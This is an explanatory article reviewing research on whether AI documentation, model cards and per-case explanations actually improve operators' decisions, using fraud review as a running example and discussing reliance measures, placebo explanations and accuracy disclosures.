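# Why documenting and explaining an AI system does not by itself improve human decisions

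## What documentation and explanations are meant to do for the person deciding

Many organisations give their staff a computer-generated score or recommendation and leave the decision to a person. Doctors receive estimates of which patients will return to hospital, judges receive estimates of who will reoffend, and fraud teams receive risk scores for payments. Such systems commonly come with two kinds of information, documentation and explanations. Documentation describes the model as a whole, including its purpose, data, measured performance and known limits. An explanation accompanies a single output and gives information about why the system produced it. Both are forms of transparency, and the research field that develops explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI.

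The operator is the person at work who sees the AI system's advice and makes the decision. Organisations often assume that an operator will decide better with good documentation and explanations than with the advice alone. This is a claim about human behaviour that researchers can test.

### One analyst, one transaction

Fraud review at an online shop is a convenient example because the decisions are small and frequent, and it usually becomes clear later whether a transaction was fraudulent. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes the process at one large merchant. A random forest, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees, scores every transaction from 0 to 1000. The system automatically approves transactions that score under 500 (82.1% of the total) and declines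 those above 617 (another 3.2%). A human analyst reviews those in between, along with some transactions that the merchant's own rules pick out.

The analyst's screen shows the billing and shipping addresses, the items, the location of the buyer's internet connection, the device, and the history of the card or account. The analyst can approve, decline or escalate. The merchant loses the goods and pays the card processor a surcharge if the analyst approves a fraudulent order, and may lose the sale and the customer if the analyst declines a genuine one. An escalated order goes to a senior analyst, who may contact the buyer and is much more likely to get the answer right, but takes far longer.

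In an invented example from that middle band, someone buys a $900 laptop on a three-year-old account where the usual spend is about $60, and the shipping address does not match the billing address. The order scores 580, which is 37 points short of an automatic decline, and the analyst cannot tell from the score alone what produced it.

### Documentation describes the model, an explanation describes one output

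The documentation would be the same for the laptop as for every other order. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024) classes it as "global" information, along with the model's overall performance and facts about its training data. Organisations often put such material in a model card, a short structured document that reports a model's intended uses, test results and limitations.

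Dou and Cao (2026), in *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences*, report the kind of figures a model card would contain. They trained a fraud model on 67,240 simulated payments, 598 of them fraudulent, and it reached a ROC-AUC of 0.885 on later data. This means the model scores a randomly chosen fraudulent payment higher than a randomly chosen genuine one about 88.5% of the time. The figure is useful for choosing between models, but it does not show how often an order with a score of 580 turns out to be fraud, which is much closer to what an analyst needs. Ma adds that developers usually estimate accuracy on held-back data, and that performance on new cases can differ.

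An explanation, by contrast, would concern the laptop order itself. It could take any of four forms.

Feature attribution scores how much each input pushed the output up or down. SHAP, a common method, starts from a base value and divides the difference between that value and the model's output among the inputs. LIME, another, makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model to the results. For the laptop, the unusual amount might contribute +70 points, the mismatched addresses +45 and the age of the account −35, with smaller contributions from other inputs. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), fraud analysts saw the six largest contributions, out of 111 available inputs, in plain language, with red marking those that raised the suspicion of fraud and green those that lowered it. A red entry describes the model's arithmetic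 and is not separate evidence against the customer. If the model gives too much weight to mismatched addresses, an accurate attribution will show that weight, and the analyst has to recognise that it is too high.

An example-based explanation shows similar past cases. The analyst might see five earlier laptop orders from old accounts to new addresses, four of which were genuine gifts. Which cases appear depends on how similarity is measured. Dou and Cao put all the inputs on a common scale and measure the distance between two payments as the square root of their average squared difference. They warn that payments close together by this measure may still differ in ways that matter to the business.

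A counterfactual explanation shows what change in the inputs would have changed the output. If the laptop had been going to the billing address, the score might have been 490 and the order would have gone through without review. Ma gives the example of a rejected loan applicant who wants to know how to get approved. The analyst cannot change the order, but can instead use a counterfactual to identify a fact that the result depends on and that may be worth checking.

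Language models can now compose written explanations. Dou and Cao instructed one to explain a payment's score of 0.93 on a scale from 0 to 1, using SHAP values and ten similar past payments whose scores differed by at least 0.2. The text attributed the gap mainly to the customer's averages over the past week and the past day. The amount of the payment had also raised the scores of the comparison payments, so it did not account for the difference. Without those instructions, the same model picked comparison payments with almost the same high score and named the amount as the strongest factor. Neither account is false, but the first explains why the score is higher than those of similar payments, while the second explains why it is high. An analyst who reads only one could easily mistake it for the full explanation.

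### From information to outcome

The case for giving operators this material rests on a chain of cause and effect. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, set out a version of it and label it a hypothesis: good explanations give users a good mental model, meaning a sound understanding of the system, and this in turn leads to appropriate trust and better performance. For an operator at work the chain has five links:

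1. The organisation produces the information, and it describes the model accurately.
2. The operator reads it.
3. The operator understands it.
4. The operator changes how far to rely on the AI, and does so on the right cases.
5. The outcome improves.

A break at any link is enough to leave decisions unchanged. Dou and Cao's system covers part of the first link. It ran three times on each of 300 payments, and all 900 texts passed an automatic check against the recorded evidence. Dou and Cao leave the question of whether fraud analysts find the texts useful to future work. An analyst with a long queue may never look at the explanation. One who does may read a red entry as proof of fraud. Another may understand the explanation perfectly but have already reached the same view from the addresses, so the decision stays the same. Correcting a decision on a $12 order may also be worth less than the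 minute it took. The fourth link can fail more harmfully, when a persuasive explanation leads the operator to accept bad advice they would otherwise have questioned.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, compare an explanation to a signal. Sending it proves little until someone confirms that the recipient received and understood it.

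There is also a mathematical reason to look hard at the middle of the chain. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, consider an ideal decider who has the inputs *x* and the model's prediction *ŷ*, and who knows how often each combination of the two goes with each true state of affairs. The system computes its explanation *z* from *x* and *ŷ* alone, so *z* cannot contain anything about the truth that *x* and *ŷ* lack. If *R* is the best expected score that a decider can reach with given information, then

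*R*(*x*, *ŷ*, *z*) = *R*(*x*, *ŷ*).

The explanation is worth nothing to the ideal decider, who already extracts all the information in the case. Its only value is that it may help real people, who miss some of that information, extract more of it. Real analysts also lack the ideal decider's knowledge of frequencies. Documentation could supply some of that knowledge, and past cases with known outcomes could supply more.

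Guo and colleagues illustrate their method with a decision about whether to perform a biopsy, using hospital records and chest X-rays. Explanations consisting of similar cases contained more information about the disease than SHAP or LIME explanations, but all of them contained far less than the patient's own data. An operator who reads the explanation instead of the patient's data therefore loses most of the available information about the disease.

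### Relying on advice, and doing better than either alone

Suppose the interface turns the score of 580 into a recommendation to decline. An analyst who follows it and declines a genuine buyer's order is over-relying on the AI, which means accepting advice that is wrong. An analyst who approves a fraudulent order is under-relying on it, which means rejecting advice that is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Escalating the order does not fit these definitions well, because the analyst has neither accepted nor rejected the advice.

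Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour observable case by case. An analyst who distrusts a system's score may still follow it because time is short. Someone who always follows a highly accurate system will get good results, but Raees and Papangelis do not count this as appropriate reliance, because the person is complying without telling good advice from bad. Researchers have not yet agreed on a formula for appropriate reliance.

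A stricter standard is complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed eight earlier experiments in which explanations appeared to help, and found complementary performance in none of them. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. An organisation that cared only about accuracy would therefore have done better using the AI alone. Where law or ethics requires a human decision, the improvement in people's accuracy still matters, so it helps to state in advance whether people with AI help will be compared with people alone or with the AI alone.

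Putting a person and a model together does not by itself produce complementary performance. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) cites work by Rastogi and colleagues for the point that one should be able to name the source of the advantage, such as information that only one of the two has. In fraud review, a reply from the customer would be an example.

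### Purposes that do not depend on the operator

The explanation of the laptop's score could be useful to people who don't decide on the order. A developer who finds that the last two digits of an internet address raise scores has found a fault in the model. A customer who learns which fact led to a refusal can contest it. An auditor can compare the uses listed in the documentation with what the merchant actually does.

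*A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) takes its list of audiences from IEEE P7001, a technical standard on transparency. The list includes safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers as well as end users and the public. *How to choose an Explainability Method?* (2021) lists compliance and monitoring as goals, and *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) includes the need to justify an action that a model's output influenced. In some settings the law requires documentation whether or not it helps staff.

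Explanations may still serve these purposes even if an experiment finds that analysts decide no better with them. An explanation that satisfies an auditor may also do nothing for the analyst. In *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?*, Langer, Oster and colleagues (2021) complain that it often remains unclear how a given explanation method is supposed to meet the wishes of the people it is for.

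### How the assumption went untested

Explanations predate the models that now prompt demand for them. MYCIN, an early expert system (a program that applies rules taken from specialists), dealt with infectious diseases and their treatment. It could answer "why" and "how" questions by displaying the steps that led to its conclusion (*Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems*, 2020). The limits of this soon became clear. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) quotes a MYCIN rule that an infected patient who lives in California's San Joaquin Valley may have a fungal infection. MYCIN could display the rule, but it had no information about why living there matters.

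Doctors wanted diagnostic systems to explain themselves. Mueller and colleagues cite a 1988 paper in which the ability to explain decisions to physicians ranked first among 15 desired abilities of these systems, while never making a wrong diagnosis ranked 14th. The ranking reflects what doctors asked for, which is weak evidence of what would improve their diagnoses. By the mid-1980s, researchers had also concluded that listing the program's steps often didn't tell users what they wanted to know, and they began to tailor explanations to the user's knowledge and goals.

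Expert systems then fell out of favour, and Mueller and colleagues describe an "Explainability Winter" from the early 1990s to the early 2010s. Interest in explainability returned in the mid-2010s with machine-learning models that even their developers found hard to understand. The abbreviation XAI dates from 2004, according to *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), but became popular only after DARPA, the American military research agency, published on the subject.

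Few papers on explainable AI include tests with people. Suh and colleagues mention an earlier survey of 23 papers from a 2017 workshop on the subject, none of which included empirical testing. Their own search found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, and they could confirm that 128 of them (0.7%) included a test of an explanation method with people. That share is probably too low, because they examined only papers whose titles or abstracts used certain phrases about human testing, but they point out that even a tenfold error would raise it only to 7%.

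User studies became more common from the late 2010s. Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, gathered 100 relevant articles. Studies that measure appropriate reliance are more recent and less common. Raees and Papangelis searched from 2018 onwards and found 22 that met their criteria, most of them published between 2023 and 2025. Twenty of the 22 used novices as participants, so this evidence includes few people who make the decision for a living, as the fraud analyst does.

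## Defining and measuring a better decision

If an analyst makes fewer mistakes after seeing a fraud score together with the inputs that contributed most to it, the cause could be the score, the content of the explanation, or just the presence of something that looks like an explanation. Researchers separate these causes by randomly assigning people to groups that see different things.

### Four groups to compare

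| Group | What the person sees |
|---|---|
| Unaided | The case |
| AI-only | The case and the AI's advice |
| Placebo explanation | The case, the advice, and text or highlighting that looks like an explanation but carries no information about the output |
| Explanation | The case, the advice, and a real explanation |

In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), Buçinca, Lin and colleagues asked 102 online workers to judge from photographs whether the fat in a meal exceeded a stated percentage. They simulated an AI that was right 75% of the time. People working alone were right 46% of the time, those who saw the AI's recommendation 68%, and those who also saw an explanation 74%.

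A study with only the first and last of these groups would show that explained AI improved accuracy by 28 points. The recommendation accounts for 22 of those points and the explanation for the other 6. If the explanation were worthless, the study would still have shown a 22-point improvement over unaided people. The stronger the AI is relative to the people, the more this comparison overstates the explanation's benefit.

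The idea for the placebo group comes from a 1978 psychology experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked people at a library copying machine to let them go first. When the job was small, 60% agreed to the request alone, 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when the researcher said "because I have to make copies", which gives no real reason.

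Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried something similar with a meal-planning app. Thirty people planned meals for an imaginary mother who dislikes salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Of the ten people given no explanations, none chose the salad. Four of the ten given real explanations chose it, as did four of the ten given a placebo explanation, which said the recommendation was best "since it was calculated by the algorithm". Groups of ten are too small to measure the effect, but the result is a good reason to include a placebo group in larger studies.

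*On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, reports the experiment on fake hotel reviews that Bansal and colleagues listed. People who saw only the model's prediction were right 61.9% of the time. Adding a heatmap that shaded the ten words with the largest weights raised this to 72.5%. Lai and Tan also tried shading words at random. People agreed with the model on 78.7% of reviews with the real heatmap and 73.4% with the random one, both higher than with the prediction alone. Guo and colleagues later reanalysed the data and estimated that, compared with the prediction alone, the real heatmap added 10 percentage points of accuracy and the random one added 7.

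Random shading cannot help anyone recognise a fake review. But people working alone were close to chance and the model was usually right, so anything that made them defer to it also made them more accurate. Telling people that the model was about 87% accurate, without explaining its verdicts, worked as well as the heatmap (74.6%). Even falsely telling them that it was only 50% accurate gave better results than showing the verdict alone.

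A placebo group cannot replace the AI-only group, though. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught chess tactics with a program that showed the best move after a mistake. One group saw only the move. A second also saw a placebo explanation, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third saw a real one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". All three then solved test puzzles without help. On a score that rewarded speed and few moves, the group with real explanations scored 0.129 and the placebo group scored 0.102. The group without explanations scored 0.110, which did not differ significantly from the score with real ones. Part of the apparent benefit over the placebo may therefore come from the placebo lowering scores. The test also measured what people had learned, not how well they decide when they can see advice.

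### Which advice people accept

Two groups can have the same accuracy and treat the advice very differently. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, make the difference visible by having people answer twice, before and after they see the advice. They then calculate two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
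- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept their own answer.

Both ratios run from 0 to 1, and a person who always told good advice from bad would score 1 on each. Cases where the person's first answer already matches the advice do not count, because nobody can tell whether a person who keeps that answer is relying on the AI or on themselves.

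Suppose two equally skilled groups of analysts review the same 100 orders, one with only the AI's advice and the other with an explanation as well.

| First answers | Orders | Right at the end, AI-only | Right at the end, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 58 | 58 | 58 |
| Only the AI right | 22 | 11 | 16 |
| Only the person right | 12 | 9 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 78 | 78 |

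Final accuracy is 78% in both groups, so accuracy alone does not reveal the explanation's effect. With the explanation, analysts corrected five more of their own mistakes, which raised the share switched from 50% to 73%, but they also abandoned five more of their own right answers, which cut the share kept from 75% to 33%.

Analysts who saw the AI's explanation followed its advice more often but were worse at telling good advice from bad. Without the explanation, analysts who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer in 50% of the cases where it was right and 25% of those where it was wrong. With the explanation, these figures were 73% and 67%. The two groups' mistakes may also differ in cost, since a wrongly approved laptop costs more than a wrongly declined phone case.

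The AI alone would have scored 80% and the analysts alone 70%, so neither group achieved complementary performance. Schemmer and colleagues give the condition for beating the AI:

share kept × cases only the person had right > (1 − share switched) × cases only the AI had right

The left side counts the right answers the person adds to the AI's, and the right side counts those the person loses by refusing good advice. Here the AI-only group adds 9 and loses 11, and the explanation group adds 4 and loses 6. If an explanation led analysts to switch to the AI's right answer in 16 of 22 cases while they still kept their own right answer in 9 of 12, accuracy would be 83%, higher than analysts or the AI could reach alone. The ceiling is 92%, which analysts would reach if they ended with the right answer every time they or the AI had it.

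Many studies use coarser measures. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 16 of the 22 studies reported the accuracy of final decisions, which would show no difference between the two groups of analysts. Ten took what the review calls the traditional view of reliance, which considers the final answer but not the first. By that measure, the AI-only analysts accept right advice in 69 of 80 cases (86%), and those with the explanation in 74 of 80 (92.5%). Both figures are high largely because 58 of the acceptances in each group are orders that the analysts had already judged correctly by themselves.

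### What the two ratios have revealed

In Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, 199 people judged 16 hotel reviews each, and about half of them saw the words that LIME had identified as influential. When people were initially wrong and the AI's advice was right, they switched to the advice 29.6% of the time without explanations and 38.9% with them, a borderline significant increase. When they were initially right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer 71.9% of the time without explanations and 69.5% with them, a difference within the range of chance. This is a mildly favorable result for explanations, since people accepted more good advice without measurably accepting more bad advice. Final accuracy was 53.9% without explanations and 56.3% with them, which was not a significant difference.

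The researchers selected the reviews so that the AI, normally 86% accurate, was wrong half the time. This gave them plenty of bad advice to study, but the accuracy figures would not apply to a workplace where the AI made mistakes at its usual rate.

*Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found a trade-off much like the one in the invented example. People who saw similar cases, with or without feature attribution, switched to correct advice more often (by 0.3% to 32.9%) than people who saw feature attribution alone. But they kept their own correct answers less often (by 1.0% to 24.6%) than people who saw no explanation. These intervals are wide, so the direction of the effects is much better established than their size.

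*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested written explanations of AI advice based on more than one type of data. The explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, they raised agreement with the AI about equally whether it was right or wrong. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the AI is right more often than not, a general increase in agreement will raise the overall appropriate reliance score even when people are no better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

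Measuring the two ratios requires asking people for a first answer, which changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues point out that people who have already worked through a case may be less inclined to accept bad advice, but may also cling to their first answer when the advice is good. They suspect this explains the low rate of switching in their experiment. A fraud analyst who sees the score as soon as the order opens hasn't formed a first answer, so a two-step study may underestimate how often that analyst would follow a wrong score. Researchers could instead predict the first answer from decisions people made without AI, but this is also only an approximation.

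### Guessing the AI's output, and asking people what they think

Experiments on real decisions are expensive, so researchers often substitute a proxy task, in which participants read an explanation and guess what the AI will decide. Success suggests that participants understand the AI, but they may not make better decisions with its help. Buçinca and colleagues gave an early demonstration of this, using the same 24 food photographs for a proxy task and a decision task. One kind of explanation showed four similar meals, and the other listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognised.

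In the proxy task, 183 people saw the true fat content and guessed the AI's answer. They were right 64% of the time whether the explanation showed similar meals or listed ingredients, and 62% said they would prefer to work with the AI that showed similar meals. In the decision task, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients and 65% trusted it more. But when the AI's recommendation was wrong, people gave the right answer 48% of the time with ingredient lists, compared with 63% with similar meals. When the recommendation was right, people did about equally well with either explanation.

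A team that compared the versions by their scores on the proxy task would have found no difference, and one that asked users of the real system which version they trusted would have chosen the worse one. Participants in the proxy task did prefer the better version, but nobody could have known it was better without running the decision task.

Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is attention. People have to study the explanation to guess the AI's output, but when judging a meal they can ignore the explanation and take the recommendation. The researchers also watched 11 people do the decision task while thinking aloud, and 8 preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy task. Talking through each decision may have made them pay more attention. An organisation that tests a new screen by sitting beside a few analysts and asking them to think aloud could easily get the same false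 impression.

The participants were lay people judging photographs, and only 19 were in the AI-only group. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

Other studies have found that what people report does not always match how well they perform. Shymanski and colleagues found no significant difference in satisfaction between their three groups of chess players, although the placebo group did worse on the test than the group with real explanations. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, people who trusted the AI more were more likely to switch to its right answers and less likely to keep their own right answers when it was wrong. A rise in trust can therefore accompany better decisions, worse ones or no change.

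*Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) studied how predictable people feel a system is. Explanations changed this feeling but not how often people correctly predicted the system's output. Trust was negatively associated with correct prediction, but perceived predictability was positively associated with it, so a carefully designed questionnaire can give some information about how well people predict a system. However, predicting the output is a proxy task, and the study did not test whether anyone made better decisions.

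### How much an explanation could add at best

The 92% ceiling in the example assumes that analysts can always work out whether they or the AI are right. The information on the screen may not be good enough for that. Guo and colleagues provide a more realistic benchmark, based on their ideal user, who makes full use of any information and so gains nothing from an explanation. They define three quantities:

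- The theoretic value is the ideal user's score with all the data on each case, minus the ideal user's score knowing only how common each outcome is. It is the most that anyone could gain from looking at individual cases.
- The human-complementary value is the ideal user's score with all the data, minus the ideal user's score knowing only what people decided without the explanation. It measures the information that people are still failing to use.
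- The behavioural value is people's average score with the explanation minus their average score without it, which requires a randomised experiment.

Suppose 60 of every 100 orders in the review queue are genuine. An ideal user who knows only this will approve every order and be right 60% of the time. If the same user could reach 90% with the full order data, the theoretic value is 30 points. Analysts who have the score but no explanation reach 78%. If an ideal user who saw only the analysts' decisions could do no better than copy them, an explanation could add at most 12 points. An explanation that raises the analysts to 80% has a behavioural value of 2 points, a sixth of that maximum.

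An organisation can estimate the first two quantities without running an experiment with explanations. It needs past cases with known outcomes, a rule for scoring decisions, and a sample of decisions that people made without explanations. If the theoretic value is close to zero, examining each case more closely will barely improve results, and no explanation is likely to help.

Guo and colleagues applied this method to two earlier experiments. In Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews, people without explanations used only about a fifth of the available information, which left plenty of room for improvement. The explanations raised accuracy, but the random heatmap achieved much of the same gain. In the other experiment, Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge whether book and beer reviews were positive. Most of the explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's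 own decisions reflected, and their effect on accuracy ranged from −2 points to +1. Guo and colleagues conclude that their method would have predicted this failure before anyone ran the study. That is plausible, but they made the calculation after the results were known, so the method still needs to be tested on experiments that have not yet been run.

Some of the estimates are also difficult to make. Operators often know things that are missing from the recorded data, such as what a customer said on the telephone. Guo and colleagues deal with this by adding people's own decisions to the information that the ideal user receives. Images and long texts are harder because they contain so much detail that a computer can match every past case to its outcome, which makes the ideal user look perfect. Guo and colleagues group similar cases to prevent this, but the resulting estimate then depends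 partly on how the cases are grouped.

A companion framework, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024), on which Guo and Hullman also worked, helps diagnose why people fall short of the benchmark. It distinguishes the loss caused by following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss caused by failing to tell cases apart. In the example of 100 orders, analysts who could not tell good advice from bad would do best to follow the AI every time, scoring 80%. Training them to rely on it more could therefore raise their score by at most 2 points. Any further improvement would require them to recognise which advice is wrong.

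### A checklist for reading a study

- Find the comparison group. Only an AI-only group can isolate the effect of adding an explanation, and only a placebo group can show whether its content mattered.
- Check that participants made the decision itself. Guesses about the AI's output and ratings of trust or satisfaction are different outcomes.
- Look for both reliance ratios. If the study reports only accuracy or agreement, ask what happened when the AI was wrong.
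- Compare the final accuracy with that of the AI alone as well as that of unaided people.
- Compare the AI's error rate in the study with its error rate at work.
- Note whether participants had to answer before they saw the advice, and whether operators would do the same.
- See who took part and how much data the researchers discarded. Shymanski and colleagues kept 208 of 371 attempts at the test puzzles.
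- Ask how much room there was for improvement. A null result means little if people were already using nearly all the information available.

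## Writing documentation that operators can act on

A model card for the fraud score would mainly serve the people who build, buy or regulate such models. Researchers have hardly tested whether it would also help the analyst with the $900 laptop order. The closest experiments gave people much less than a card, either a single figure for the AI's accuracy or a sentence about the kind of case it gets wrong.

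### The standard documents and their readers

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that every released model come with a record of one to two pages. The proposal was a response to cases such as commercial face recognition systems that made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women. These errors were discovered only after the systems were in use.

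The proposed model card has nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. The main idea is to report performance separately for different groups and conditions, and for combinations of them. An overall figure can hide a group on which the model does badly, and separate figures for women and for darker-skinned people can still hide poor results for darker-skinned women. The section on intended use also lists uses to avoid, such as running a model on short texts or colour photographs.

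A datasheet does a similar job for a dataset. The name comes from electronics, where manufacturers publish datasheets describing how each component performs in tests. Instructions for use are a third kind of document, which a system's supplier writes for the organisation that will run it.

Mitchell and colleagues list their intended readers: machine-learning practitioners, model developers, software developers, policymakers, organisations considering a purchase, technically knowledgeable individuals, and people whom the model affects. The list omits the operator, who sees one output and has to decide what to do about it.

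### What developers write in practice

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In October 2022 the site held 74,970 models, of which 32,111 had a model card. The researchers searched the cards for each standard section.

| Section | All 32,111 cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
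| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had made the model. Far fewer described how well it works or where it fails, which an operator would most want to know. The sections that covered these topics were often of little use to operators. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89.2% of limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model was not for production use. Evaluation sections tended to give one result for the whole test set.

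Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, read 132 documents by hand, 30 of which were not presented as model cards. Only 32% described when people should not use the model. They scored only whether a topic appeared, but also noticed that many entries were vague. One card described its model as a Dutch language model but didn't state whether it would work on news, reviews or transcribed speech. By contrast, a guard reviewing night-time footage could act on Nvidia's card for a model that detects people in images, which warned of poor results in dark lighting, on objects smaller than 10 by 10 pixels, and on objects more than 20% hidden.

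Limitations sections may be rare partly because they are hard to write. In Hugging Face's *User Studies*, eight people with jobs ranging from engineer to lawyer ranked uses and limitations among the hardest sections to write. These studies mostly cover public models from several years ago, and a company's internal documentation could be better or worse.

Liang and colleagues also added detailed cards, averaging about 600 words, to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. They compared downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models. In one batch of 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29.0%, while the comparison group showed no significant change. In the other batch, of 26 models, they rose by 2.2%, against 2.4% in the comparison group. The researchers suspect that the Thanksgiving holiday masked an effect in the larger batch. Even if the cards caused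 the 29.0% rise, downloads don't measure the decisions people later made with the models.

### What analysts could not use

For *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues interviewed 30 people. Ten were experts in fields such as machine learning, language technology and AI ethics. The other 20 were analysts in industries such as finance, insurance and retail. These analysts used models at work but had no degree-level training in machine learning, statistics or computer science.

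The analysts thought aloud while reading a real model card from Hugging Face for a classifier that labels sentences as positive or negative. Almost half could not correctly say what the model did. Four took it for a general text classifier and could not predict its outputs, and one mistook the training dataset for the model. Three who answered correctly were unsure of their answer.

Much of the trouble was with the writing. Readers complained about jargon, too much text and the lack of a plain summary of the model's purpose. One analyst would give up after searching hard for 30 to 40 seconds. Another agreed that unintended uses mattered but asked how anyone could know which uses were unintended. The experts had warned that lay readers would struggle with terms such as precision and recall, and operators at work have misread precision figures on their screens.

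The researchers then showed the analysts a card of their own design. It began with the model's purpose, defined its terms and included warnings where results for a subgroup came from too few examples. Readers could also type in sentences and see how the model classified them. Eighteen of the 20 analysts found it easier to read and understand. Many of the helpful features, such as the layout, plain wording and warnings, would work just as well on paper. Interactivity can also be a drawback. In Hugging Face's study, most respondents found an interactive card by one of the same researchers overwhelming.

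The comparison somewhat favors the interactive card because every analyst read the static card first and so already knew something about the model. With the static card, they also had to piece together information about two related models. The analysts were considering whether a model would suit their work, which comes before using its output to decide a case.

More recent work on formats has the same gap. In *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), compliance experts rated a short card 69 and a full report 58 on a standard usability scale, but a usable document can still leave decisions unchanged. *EvalCards* (2025), a proposal for reporting test results, calls for studies of whether readers can find the test conditions and recognise unsupported claims. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) had already noted that no evaluation conclusively showed whether, or for whom, information about a model was useful. This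 still fairly describes the evidence on complete model cards.

### Telling people how accurate the AI is

Researchers have tested individual facts from a card more directly, including the accuracy figure. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports three experiments with 3,793 people in total. Participants read about two people who had met at a speed-dating event and predicted whether one would want to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their answer.

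In the first experiment, some participants heard nothing about the model's accuracy, and others heard that it was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% on earlier data. Everyone saw the same predictions. After 20 cases they learned their own score and the model's, which was always 80%, and then did 20 more.

Before this feedback, people who had been told the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more often than those who had been told 60%, 70% or nothing. The predictions were identical, so the higher figures could not have helped anyone recognise which ones were wrong. They made people more willing to follow the model in general. Yin and colleagues measured how often people followed the model, but not whether their final answers improved.

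Feedback weakened the effect. The stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer before they saw its results, and 1.4% afterwards. In the second experiment, the difference between people told 60% and people told 90% disappeared once they learned that the model had been right only 55% of the time. In the third experiment, which compared stated accuracies of 50% and 90%, people told the higher figure still followed the model more after the same feedback. An inflated figure can therefore keep influencing people who have seen evidence against it. A fraud analyst, who learns only later whether an order was genuine, may take even longer to correct for it.

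Stating an AI's accuracy can improve decisions when the AI is much better than the person and the person would otherwise ignore it, as in Lai and Tan's experiment with fake hotel reviews. But people do not always act on this information. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were told that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. They scored 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing its answers, and 48.8% when explanations were added. They would probably have done much better by accepting every answer. Because all of them received the accuracy figure, however, we cannot tell from this experiment how much it helped. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reviews earlier work and reports mixed findings on methods such as accuracy information, explanations and introductory training.

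An overall figure is also limited because it is the same for every case. At best, it could lead the analysts in the earlier example to follow the AI every time, a gain of two orders in 100. To do better than the AI, they need to know which of its recommendations to doubt.

### Telling people where the AI fails

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this kind of information, and their experiment is the strongest evidence for documentation so far. They recruited 225 people for three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. For each task, one group worked alone, a second saw the AI's answers, and a third also saw a short warning on certain types of case, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

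Each person judged 30 cases. The researchers fixed the AI's accuracy at 95% on 20 ordinary cases. The other ten were difficult, and the AI was right on 40% of one group of five and 20% of the other. The warnings appeared only on these ten cases.

| Task | Cases with warnings | Overall accuracy with warnings, compared with working alone | Accuracy on the cases with warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Under 50 words; more than three exclamation marks | Higher (plausible range 6 to 22 points) | No significant difference between groups |
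| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers; meadows and golf courses | No significant difference | No significant difference between groups |
| Birds | Two kinds of wren; two kinds of woodpecker | Higher (plausible range 0 to 16 points) | Woodpeckers: higher than with the AI's answers alone |

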